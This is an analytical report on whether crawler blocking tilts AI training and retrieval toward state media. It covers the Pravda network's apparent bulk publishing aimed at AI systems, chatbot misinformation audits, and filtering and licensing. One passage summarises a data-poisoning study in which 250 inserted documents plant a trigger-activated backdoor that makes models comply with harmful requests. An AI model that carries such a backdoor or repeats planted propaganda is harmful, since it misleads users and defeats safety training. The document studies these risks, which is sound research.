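About 30,000 state-media pages make up 17.8% of the Uyghur text, while roughly a million make up only 0.2% of the Chinese text. The Uyghur share can't all be attributed to the Chinese government. About two-fifths of the pages come from outlets with no label, and the "controlled" group includes American-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia, because State Media Monitor reclassified their parent agency in 2025. A high share isn't always a problem. In Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the state-media pages come from independent public broadcasting,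 and a model would probably be worse without them.

Counting pages by website also misses copies on other sites. For Chinese, Waight and colleagues found a match rate about eight times the share that Li and colleagues found by looking at web addresses. The two teams used different corpora and definitions, but we would expect a large gap if most state text appears on sites the state doesn't run. The same may be true of Uyghur and Turkmen.

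In a corpus this small, one publisher's decision to block crawlers could matter a great deal, since a news site with 10,000 articles would supply about 6% of the Uyghur text. But widespread blocking is known mostly among large English-language publishers, and state media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. So the evidence that agenda-driven text changes answers is strongest in languages where nobody has shown that blocking is common.

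Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues infer that a sharp rise from late 2024 was caused by publishers opting out of crawlers, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

The 93% is less alarming when each group is measured as a share of all English pages. Controlled state media went from about 0.14% to 0.18% of those pages, while independent state media fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Almost all of the change is a loss of text from independent public broadcasters. This supports premise 2 for one small group of outlets, but doesn't show whether any model's answers changed as a result.

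### When a model retrieves state media

Researchers can change the mix of sources much more easily in retrieval, where a model reads articles before answering, than in training. Li and colleagues tested four models from 2024 this way, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asked which country a territory belongs to, in English or in the language of one of the countries that claim it. In one condition, a question in Russian about Crimea came with articles from Russian state media only. In another, the articles came from the state media of every country that claims the territory.

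The outlets describe the same events very differently. A Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Outlets controlled by Russia also publish far more for foreign readers than Ukraine's do. The study's sample contained 215,984 English articles from Russia's outlets and 4,066 from Ukraine's.

When the articles came from one country, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments aim at foreign readers. When the articles came from all the claimants, a model's answers were more consistent from one language to another, but they also agreed least with Wikipedia. The researchers used Wikipedia as their measure of accuracy, though it is a debatable authority on who owns disputed land.

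A real search tool would normally find other sources too. The test shows how much answers can change when a model retrieves only state media, which is most likely in a small language or on a subject that few independent outlets cover. It also used older models, and Li and colleagues leave checking whether newer ones behave the same way to later work.

### Losing sight of the source

Someone who reads an article on Xinhua's website can see that it comes from China's state news agency and take that into account. If a chatbot repeats the article's claims from its training, the user sees only the chatbot's name. Brandon Stewart, one of the Nature researchers, told Princeton SPIA that models "separate the message from the messenger". He and his colleagues call this laundering, and they fear it could make state messages more persuasive. Their studies didn't test whether people believe a claim more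 readily when its origin is hidden.

Much of the information about where a text originated is lost before training begins. Most of the matching documents in CulturaX came from sites with no known link to the government or the news business, so even a developer who recorded every web address would often see only the site that copied the text. Retrieval can preserve more of this information because the system can link to the page it used, but that page may be a copy.

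Models also leave out the names of reliable sources. A model that learned of a corruption case from a newspaper's investigation may state the facts without naming the newspaper. The user then can't tell a claim based on months of reporting from one based on a government script.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies measures how blocking crawlers affects a model's answers. The state-coordinated text in CulturaX predates the wave of blocking, since the newest part of the dataset is from January 2023, seven months before OpenAI explained how to refuse its crawler. Blocking therefore can't explain the tilt, though it could worsen it by removing competing text. China's scripts also differ from most agenda-driven text because a powerful state repeats the same wording across hundreds of outlets and censors the alternatives. A drug company or an advocacy group can't do that. Even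 a network that plants text on purpose, as researchers suspect Pravda of doing, can't silence its critics.

For a direct test, researchers could train larger versions of Fan and colleagues' two models, one with the sites that opted out and one without them, and ask both about contested political subjects. The test could cover recent subjects only if publishers supplied the articles they wrote after they began blocking.

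A cheaper test could adapt the Llama experiment by training copies of one model on different mixtures of scripted news and independent reporting. The number of articles and the events they covered would stay the same, but scripted news would make up 10% of the articles for one copy, 19% for another and 50% for a third. If the answers at 19% were hardly different from those at 10%, a skew of the size in the earlier example would do little harm, at least in a model of that kind.

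The researchers would also need to train copies on data with independent articles removed but no scripted ones added, to test whether the share of scripted text matters or only its amount. Every copy would need the same post-training in the language of the questions, because that stage weakened the effect in the original experiment. Judges would have to score accuracy and slant separately, since one can improve while the other gets worse, as happened with the territorial disputes.

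## Planted propaganda and topics that good sources leave uncovered

China's government scripts news for its own citizens, and any effect on chatbots may be accidental. Researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that Common Crawl has archived extensively, deliberately publishes for AI systems. A chatbot could repeat the network's stories because they were planted to influence AI systems (LLM grooming) or because good sources don't cover the topic (a data void). The two explanations lead to different conclusions about blocking AI crawlers.

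LLM grooming means publishing text in bulk so that language models learn or retrieve it. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, used the term for the Pravda network's suspected strategy. A data void is a topic on which good sources have published so little that poor ones dominate the search results, which can happen without anyone planning it. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that spread it.

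### What each explanation predicts

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, explain how to distinguish the effects of planted propaganda ("grooming") from those of gaps in good coverage ("data voids"). If grooming works, chatbots should refer to the planted sites on many kinds of question, including well-covered ones such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. If data voids are the cause, the references should appear mostly on obscure questions and disappear where major news outlets have reported the facts.

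The test doesn't fully separate grooming from data voids, because large amounts of planted text might succeed only where nothing competes with them. A successful grooming campaign would then produce the same pattern as data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda's does, because its sites copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

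Under the grooming explanation, planted text competes with everything else a model reads, so each publisher that blocks crawlers may slightly increase the planted text's influence. Under the data-void explanation, one good page may be enough to correct an answer, so dozens of newspapers could block crawlers without doing any harm, as long as one that had covered the subject stayed open.

### The Pravda network

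The network began publishing in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and produce no original reporting. There are separate sites for particular countries and for subjects such as NATO and Donald Trump.

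By early 2025 the network had about 150 sites, and the American Sunlight Project estimated that it published 3.6 million articles a year. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, a report for NewsGuard, count nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025.

Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the main English-language sites had an average of 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for RT, Russia's state broadcaster. This is the best evidence that the network has a purpose other than reaching people, but it doesn't prove that the purpose is to influence AI. A contractor paid by output would also publish millions of articles that nobody read, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

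NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025, he told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard doesn't say that Dougan runs the Pravda sites, so his remark shows that Russian propagandists want to influence AI, but not what the Pravda sites are for.

Other websites help the network's pages spread by linking to them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) traced links to the network from Wikipedia in many languages, and most of those links led to the network's oldest site. Marc Faddoul, who runs the non-profit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that even articles exposing the Pravda sites could push those sites up the search results, because search engines rank a page partly by how many other pages link to it.

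### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

The best-known figure on the network comes from *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit that NewsGuard published in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread. They put each story to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Some of the requests included instructions for getting round a chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false story in about a third of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48% and gave no useful reply in 18%.

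On 22 April 2025, less than seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's stories, and three were about claims that major media had widely debunked. The other five were about details that appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

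| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Stories or questions | 15 false stories, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The audits differ much less on how often Pravda sites turn up than on how often chatbots repeat the stories. (The 12% is for links to articles that contain false claims, which appeared in 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers.)

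The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had never banned Trump's social media app, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of their 32 answers to that question linked to a Pravda site. A question that assumes a falsehood is a fair test, because people ask such questions. But the 33% combines those questions with neutral ones and with requests written as if by propagandists, so it isn't the rate an ordinary user would see.

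Scoring explains some of the rest. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers linked to a Pravda site without confirming the claim. Ten of them said reports conflicted, and ten called the claim unverified. Stricter scoring that counted all twenty as misinformation would raise the rate only from 5% to about 10%. Also counting cautious answers with no Pravda link might raise it further.

At least two questions appeared word for word in both audits. One was whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. In NewsGuard's test, four of ten chatbots repeated the story and cited Pravda articles. In the later test, only Grok linked to Pravda, in six of its eight answers. The other question was whether Trump had ordered the closure of an American military facility in Greece. One of NewsGuard's chatbots refuted the claim but listed three Pravda articles among its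 sources, while none of the 32 later answers linked to Pravda. By then NewsGuard's debunks had been online for weeks and may have supplied the missing coverage, though the two tests also used different sets of chatbots.

The effigy story also shows how hard it is to assign blame. A separate Russian operation, Storm-1516, staged the video, and the Pravda sites passed it on. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, some Storm-1516 stories reach chatbots unintentionally, after spreading widely enough to appear in search results. Lawfare treats LLM grooming as a separate, deliberate tactic.

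Pravda looks less important in NewsGuard's own numbers than in its headline. About 151 answers repeated a false story, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a Pravda article that contained one, so at least 95 repeated a story without linking to the network. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. Others may have relied on the outlets that Pravda copies, and NewsGuard concedes that if every Pravda site were removed, the same falsehoods would still be available from their original publishers. NewsGuard also has an interest in the result. Four days after publishing the audit, NewsGuard (2025) launched a service that supplies AI companies with data on foreign influence operations.

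### How strong the evidence for data voids is

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims linked to Pravda, compared with 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers to the most obscure questions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each chatbot tended to give the same links every time it was asked the same question. Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers to three of the questions. The paper's significance tests use all 416 answers, but there were only 52 combinations of a chatbot and a question, and Pravda links appeared in five of them. If those five were random, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none involved a widely debunked question. The pattern fits the data void explanation, but it could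 easily be due to chance.

Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. The claims may have come from its training data, from other pages it retrieved or from guessing. Alyukov and colleagues think guessing is unlikely to be the main cause, because different chatbots gave wrong answers to the same questions and none made up links.

The audit also can't show whether grooming works through training, because all four chatbots could search the web, and the links in an answer show only what a chatbot retrieved.

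### Later audits

Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, tested four chatbots for ISD, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism. He asked each one 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages and collected 300 answers. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the answers. That category includes RT, Sputnik and sites with ties to Russian intelligence, as well as the Pravda network, which accounted for only two links in the whole test.

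Wording mattered here too. Chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions that leaned towards Russia's view, and 24% of answers to requests that demanded support for it. If NewsGuard's figure varied with wording in the same proportions, it would have been about 20% instead of 33% with neutral questions alone. This estimate is rough, because ISD counted citations and a chatbot can cite RT while disagreeing with it, but it suggests that wording can't explain the whole difference between 33% and 5%.

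ISD's neutral questions covered topics that newspapers report on regularly, such as divisions within NATO and the obstacles to peace, so data voids are a poor explanation for the 11%. Some of those citations may have been reasonable, since a chatbot describing Russia's position in peace talks has good reason to cite the Russian government. Others were harder to defend. ChatGPT's answers in three languages cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes through an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it, so readers might not have recognised the source.

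NewsGuard has continued to test chatbots on false news stories of every kind. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the leading chatbots repeated 35% of false claims in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had put the rate at only 20% in July. Chatbots are unlikely to have got so much worse in a month. The choice of claims probably explains more of the difference, and the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which found a rate of just over 28% in January 2026, tested only ten claims.

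Some increase is still plausible, because chatbots that once declined to discuss the news now look it up and sometimes find unreliable pages. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more useful for some questions but also led them to spread more falsehoods.

The language of the question can also matter. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found that ten chatbots failed on more than half of the questions in Russian and in Chinese, though it counted refusals to answer as failures. ISD found little difference between the five languages it tested, all Western European.

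In late April 2026, Marchl and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests on pro-Kremlin claims, asking the free version of Claude about ten false claims that Russian sources had spread since January. Claude repeated a claim in three of 20 answers to the kinds of question ordinary users ask, and cited Russian state-affiliated media or Pravda sites each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in about 4% of answers to similar questions. Claude had usually come first in NewsGuard's rankings, so the rise from about 4% to 15% is worth watching, but it depends on only three answers and may not last.

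In one answer, Claude confirmed a claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing the river Tisza to escape the draft. A Russian operation had attributed the figure to Human Rights Watch, and eleven Pravda sites had spread it. Claude linked to a Pravda site and to an RT article that didn't contain the figure. Ukrainian officials put deaths on all the country's borders at 70 in four years.

### What the training archive holds

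These tests mostly concern retrieval. In its April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab looked for evidence about training. The archive held 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab writes that this "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

That prediction goes well beyond the evidence, because pages in an archive still have to pass a developer's filters. DFRLab tested what a model had learned by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it could continue the text. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, which has not gone through post-training. DFRLab couldn't run the test on the Pravda network because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023.

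In a test, one major model reproduced almost word for word an RT article from January 2023, which claimed that the United States was operating biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and DFRLab thinks this repetition explains why the model could reproduce it. The result is good evidence that Russian state media got into the model's training data. It doesn't show that a chatbot built on the model would tell a user that the laboratories exist, because the model may also have been trained on many articles that refute the claim.

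Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a website run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. This method can't show which happened.

A Chinese network called Glassbridge failed because its pages load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so the archive contains empty pages. But the network's press releases appear as ordinary text, so the model could reproduce one from China's state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq War. The success of planted text evidently depends a good deal on chance and web design.

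### How little inserted text can affect a model

To support its warning, DFRLab cites a study that it says shows 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. The study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. It tested something much narrower than this summary suggests: whether inserted documents could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the behaviour was to produce gibberish.

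The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The backdoor failed with 100 inserted documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

In further experiments, the trigger made one model switch from English to German and made others comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues did not try to make any model present a false claim as true or favour a government, and they didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor weakened. DFRLab's statement that only a full retrain can remove harmful content from a model is therefore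 stronger than the study supports.

The result bears on premise 4, which left open whether a model responds to the amount of agenda-driven text or to its share. For backdoors, the amount matters. If planted claims worked the same way, blocking would hardly matter, because reputable text wouldn't weaken the effect of the planted text even if every newspaper admitted crawlers. But a backdoor's trigger phrase presumably appears almost nowhere else in the training text, so, as in a perfect data void, nothing contradicts the inserted documents. Claims about vaccines or Ukraine compete with many other pages on the same subject, so for them the share could still matter.

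Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, came closer to testing ordinary misinformation. They put medical falsehoods into a model's training data at a rate of 0.001%. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful completions then rose by 4.8% in response to adversarial prompts. These prompts are meant to draw out bad answers, so the increase may not apply to the questions patients normally ask. The experiment also did not test political slant.

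The scores of Alber and colleagues' model on standard language tests did not change, which should make us cautious about Fan and colleagues' compliance-gap results. Fan and colleagues' average scores barely moved when they removed the sites that had opted out, but such averages can miss a change in harmful answers. Alber and colleagues built a check that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught about 92% of the harmful answers, though roughly a fifth of its warnings were false alarms.

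By this measure, there are too many Pravda pages in Common Crawl to dismiss, but their number alone doesn't prove that they have any effect. The 40,000 English pages would make up 0.002% of a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, or roughly 0.0002% of a year's crawls. These are shares of pages before filtering, whereas the medical study measured a share of training data. A share of the whole archive is also a poor guide to influence, because Pravda's pages could be a negligible part of the training text about NATO but most of the text about a supposed laboratory in Armenia.

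### What arrives through training and what through retrieval

False stories about recent events reach users mainly through retrieval. The claims in NewsGuard's 2026 test of Claude were at most four months old, so Claude probably did not learn them in training, and its answers linked to pages that repeated them. This kind of harm can spread within days, but a developer can also end it quickly by removing the site from the chatbot's search. The same story may still return on another site, as the reposted RT article did.

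Training is a more likely route for older claims that many sites have repeated, such as the story about Ukrainian laboratories, and for the slant that Waight and colleagues found in answers about China. Those effects can persist when the chatbot doesn't search, and the user then has no link showing where they came from. Nobody has yet shown that the Pravda network has changed a model's answers through training. DFRLab could repeat its test on an open model with more recent training data, but it would also need to ask a finished chatbot the same questions, because a model can recall an article without endorsing it.

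Which crawlers publishers block matters more than whether they block any. Blocking GPTBot and CCBot can't cause the failures that most of these audits measured, because chatbots can still find the publisher's pages when they search.

### Whether a block can create a data void

A publisher can create a data void in search results only if it blocks the crawlers that search or fetch pages for users and is the only good source on the subject. Among the publishers that FT Strategies examined, blocking ChatGPT's search crawler was less than half as common as blocking GPTBot.

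A fabricated story can mislead an AI system even when no news site blocks crawlers, because newspapers don't report on events that never happened. The story starts out in a data void that only a debunk can fill. Claude told NewsGuard's testers that the French magazine Le Point had reported on 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserting in France. The magazine had published no such report, and Claude cited a Pravda site, apparently without checking Le Point's own. Opening the magazine's website to more crawlers would have helped only if Claude had looked there and treated the absence of an article as evidence.

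Crawler access matters more for debunks. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checker PolitiFact. As the title suggests, models can do better when they have good evidence to read. If a fact-checker blocks search crawlers, a chatbot may find the false story without its correction. NewsGuard keeps its catalogue of false claims and debunks proprietary, which makes commercial sense but leaves fewer corrections for chatbots to find.

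Blocking is most likely to leave chatbots without a good source when only one outlet has covered a true story. Suppose only one regional newspaper sent a reporter to a chemical spill. If the newspaper blocks only training crawlers, a chatbot can still search for the story and read it the next morning. If it also blocks OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot and the crawlers that fetch pages for users, the best page left may be the chemical company's press release. Even if everything in the press release is accurate, the user gets only the company's account.

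Nobody has measured how often this happens. Alyukov and colleagues mention that people can create data voids artificially, but they didn't check whether the outlets that covered their subjects were blocking crawlers. Researchers could test this by asking chatbots about stories that only certain local newspapers had covered, before and after those newspapers started blocking search crawlers. Repeating the test with similar newspapers that didn't block them would show how much the answers would have changed anyway. The researchers would also need to record which pages the chatbots cited instead, because an answer based on a press release does more harm than a reply that nothing was found.

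## Whether developers can correct the mix by filtering, weighting and licensing

Blocking changes what crawlers collect, but developers still decide what to train on. Premise 5 is that they don't correct for this change. They could discard unwanted pages, train on some sources more often than others, or pay for text their crawlers can't collect. Any of these can change how much of the training data comes from each source, but only paying can add a fact that appeared solely in a newspaper that blocks crawlers.

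### Scoring pages for educational value

The best-documented quality filter is the one used to build FineWeb-Edu. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they had Meta's Llama 3 model score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational subject. It gets a third if it introduces ideas from the school curriculum and is coherent, and the last two if it resembles a good textbook chapter or lesson.

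The researchers then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate Llama's scores. Software turns each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and the classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and kept the 1.3 trillion tokens from pages that scored 3 or more. A small model trained on this selection scored 37% on MMLU, up from 33% with unselected text, and 57% on the science test ARC, up from 46%. Apertus started from a larger version of FineWeb-Edu.

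The filter is good at finding text that helps with exams, but its scoring instructions don't cover whether a page is true, who published it or what it leaves out. As a result, it may score polished propaganda above ordinary journalism, though it should reject incoherent propaganda. Suppose a foreign ministry publishes a clear, well-organised history of a disputed province and omits the other country's claim. The page could easily score 3 or 4 because it covers a school subject in coherent prose. A local newspaper's report on a chemical spill would probably score 1 or 2 because it doesn't teach anything on the curriculum.

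Penedo and colleagues found that their classifier strongly favours pages on "History, Culture, Politics", where slant matters most. They checked the filtered text for bias in how it uses words for gender, religion and age, but that check doesn't cover political slant. FineWeb's simpler filters, which test things like punctuation and repeated lines, don't address slant either. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured the fall in highly rated news in text that had already passed those filters.

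A developer could write new instructions for scoring pages by slant. This would take modest computing power, since running the educational classifier over all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours. But the scoring model may be slanted itself, as the commercial models were when they answered questions about China in Chinese. It would also judge one page at a time, and a page that misleads by omission looks fine until someone compares it with another account.

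### TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda

One developer, the Latvian company Tilde, has filtered for propaganda directly and explained how it did so. Its model, TildeOpen, has 30 billion weights and covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) write in *TildeOpen LLM* that, as far as they know, nobody had used such an approach in training a language model before.

They first filtered by web address, removing sites in every language that were on public blacklists or their own lists, including domains under EU sanctions. Since March 2022 the EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets, and national regulators such as Latvia's media council have added more domains. The researchers count the Pravda network among the sanctioned sites. They describe this step as a legal obligation, "not a research decision or an editorial choice".

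They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics based on which words tend to appear together. They then deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Their main reason is that Russian law already suppresses opposing views. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and the state also restricts speech about LGBT rights. Most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia, so the text crawlers find on these subjects mostly reflects the official view, whatever Russians believe. Text in the model's other languages comes from places where people can disagree in public.

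The argument from censorship is stronger than the other argument, which relies on NewsGuard's 33% figure, because that figure comes from a mix of neutral and leading questions. The censorship argument would hold even if the Pravda network had no effect.

Nobody has measured whether the filter worked. Bergmanis and colleagues didn't have the resources to train a second model without it, and they didn't test for political bias. They warn that TildeOpen may still produce Russian propaganda. They explain that the standard bias tests don't cover most of the model's languages and that translating American tests would be misleading. But the method Waight and colleagues used on commercial models would avoid much of that difficulty. Someone could give TildeOpen brief post-training, ask it the same questions about Ukraine in Russian and in Latvian, and compare the answers.

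The filter deletes by topic, so it removes an exiled Russian journalist's articles against the war along with the state broadcaster's coverage. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. When a user asks in Russian about the war, the model has to rely mostly on what it learned in other languages, and the studies of China suggest that such knowledge carries over only partly.

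### Copies on ordinary sites

Filtering by domain works only if the text stays on its publisher's site. Removing every official Chinese outlet from CulturaX, one of TildeOpen's sources, would have left most of the copied state text in place, because it was on unrelated sites.

The Chinese state broadcaster's press release about its Iraq War documentary is a smaller example. DFRLab traced it to PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes announcements for anyone who pays. A list of propaganda sites would probably not include PR Newswire, and blocking it would also remove many harmless company announcements.

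A developer has to compare the text itself to catch copies. The matching software that Waight and colleagues used to find state-coordinated passages could also serve as a filter if the developer had a good collection of the originals. It would wrongly remove some articles that quote a government to criticise it, and it would miss reworded claims. Rewording now takes little effort, and DFRLab reports that the Pravda network already uses AI tools.

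DFRLab recommends auditing public archives and filtering them before training. It expects smaller developers and those who release open models to need this most, because they rely more on public crawls and are less likely to check them carefully.

### Training on the open sources more often

A developer can repeat good pages instead of removing bad ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers use measured blocking rates to adjust how heavily they sample each kind of source, though they didn't test the idea. In the earlier example, sources withdrew 55% of the reliable text and 4% of the agenda-driven text. A developer could undo that skew by dividing the amount of remaining reliable text by 0.45 and the amount of remaining agenda-driven text by 0.96.

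| | Before blocking | After blocking | Times sampled | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable text | 90 | 40.5 | 1 ÷ 0.45 = 2.22 | 90 |
| Agenda-driven text | 10 | 9.6 | 1 ÷ 0.96 = 1.04 | 10 |

The agenda-driven share falls from 19% back to 10%. Correcting the measured change in FineWeb would take an even smaller adjustment. Highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% of the text to 0.26%, so to restore their share, a developer would have to use each of their pages about 1.8 times on average, which would lengthen training by roughly 0.2%.

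But repeating pages can't restore missing facts. Suppose 100 newspapers each break one local story, and 55 of them block crawlers. Repeating each of the other 45 stories about 2.2 times would return newspapers' share of the training data to its original level, but the 55 blocked stories would still be missing.

The method also assumes that outlets that still allow crawlers resemble those that block them. Pollsters make the same assumption when they give extra weight to the few people in a group who answer the phone. The assumption looks doubtful here because politically neutral outlets block GPTBot far more often than partisan ones. A developer who gave more weight to accurate outlets that still allow crawlers might improve accuracy while adding slant. Weighting by political position as well would help, but only for the few thousand outlets that have been rated.

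Bergmanis and colleagues used no document more than 2.5 times in training, citing evidence that models become more likely to memorise text after three or four repetitions. The factor of 2.22 in the example is just within that limit, but if 75% of reliable sources on a subject blocked crawlers, the factor would be 4, which is above it.

The researchers who trained TildeOpen made up for a shortage of text in small languages by repeating what they had. They repeated the Latvian text more than twice on average. In a small test by professional editors, the model made fewer than one mistake per 100 words of Latvian, compared with almost ten for Google's Gemma 2, but Gemma 2 did better on exam questions that test knowledge. This is what we would expect if repetition improves a model's command of a language more than its knowledge of facts, though the evidence is weak because the two models differ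 in many other ways.

### Paying for the missing text

A licensing deal can restore the missing articles, but it can also open a site to only one developer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in September 2025 that The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other companies' AI crawlers. A corpus built from Common Crawl may lack articles from all six, even if OpenAI has them.

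Earlier deals often covered training. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* describes the 2025 agreements as typically allowing it. The New York Times' contract with Amazon explicitly allows training, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025), but excludes Wirecutter, the newspaper's product-review site. The contract is reportedly worth $20 million to $25 million a year, according to CJR.

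Newer deals are more often for retrieval. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a newsletter's count of public agreements, lists two deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. Anthropic paid a news publisher for the first time in November (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). The publisher was the Associated Press, and the agreement lets Claude show its results on election night and credit it as the source, according to IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026). A feed of vote counts makes answers more accurate that evening but doesn't improve the text used to train the next model.

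Yahoo has joined a collective licensing scheme for AI content. According to a description quoted in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, the scheme pays publishers based on how much of their content an AI product uses and whether the product credits them. They may earn less when the product uses an article only to check a fact. The scheme could reach publishers too small to negotiate alone, but it pays for text that appears in or supports an answer, and nobody can trace an answer back to one article in the training data.

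Other deals in 2026 could cover either use. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year to use its content in AI products, and that OpenAI's agreements with India's two largest newspaper groups may be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. The magazine publisher Condé Nast has also signed a multi-year deal with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

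At these prices, a university laboratory couldn't license one major newspaper, let alone a representative set of them. Developers that can't pay often rely on public crawls and have the least capacity to filter them. The largest companies are therefore the most likely to correct the skew through licensing, while it remains in models that anyone can download and build on.

Small publishers have trouble selling, too. An interviewee told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Each contract then brings in a lot of text, but a large publisher isn't necessarily a reliable one. A country's biggest newspaper is also unlikely to have covered every council meeting. Tobitt reports that more than 30 owners of American local papers, with about 400 titles between them, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. But Apple has offered a partnership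 for its assistant Siri to more than 20 news organisations, some of them local, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer has corrected its training mix. Penedo and colleagues noted in 2024 that the training data for Llama 3 and Mixtral was not public, even though anyone could download the models, and that little was known about how the developers had prepared it. Outsiders can learn little more from the licensing contracts, because neither Apple nor Anthropic has disclosed the financial terms of its deals.

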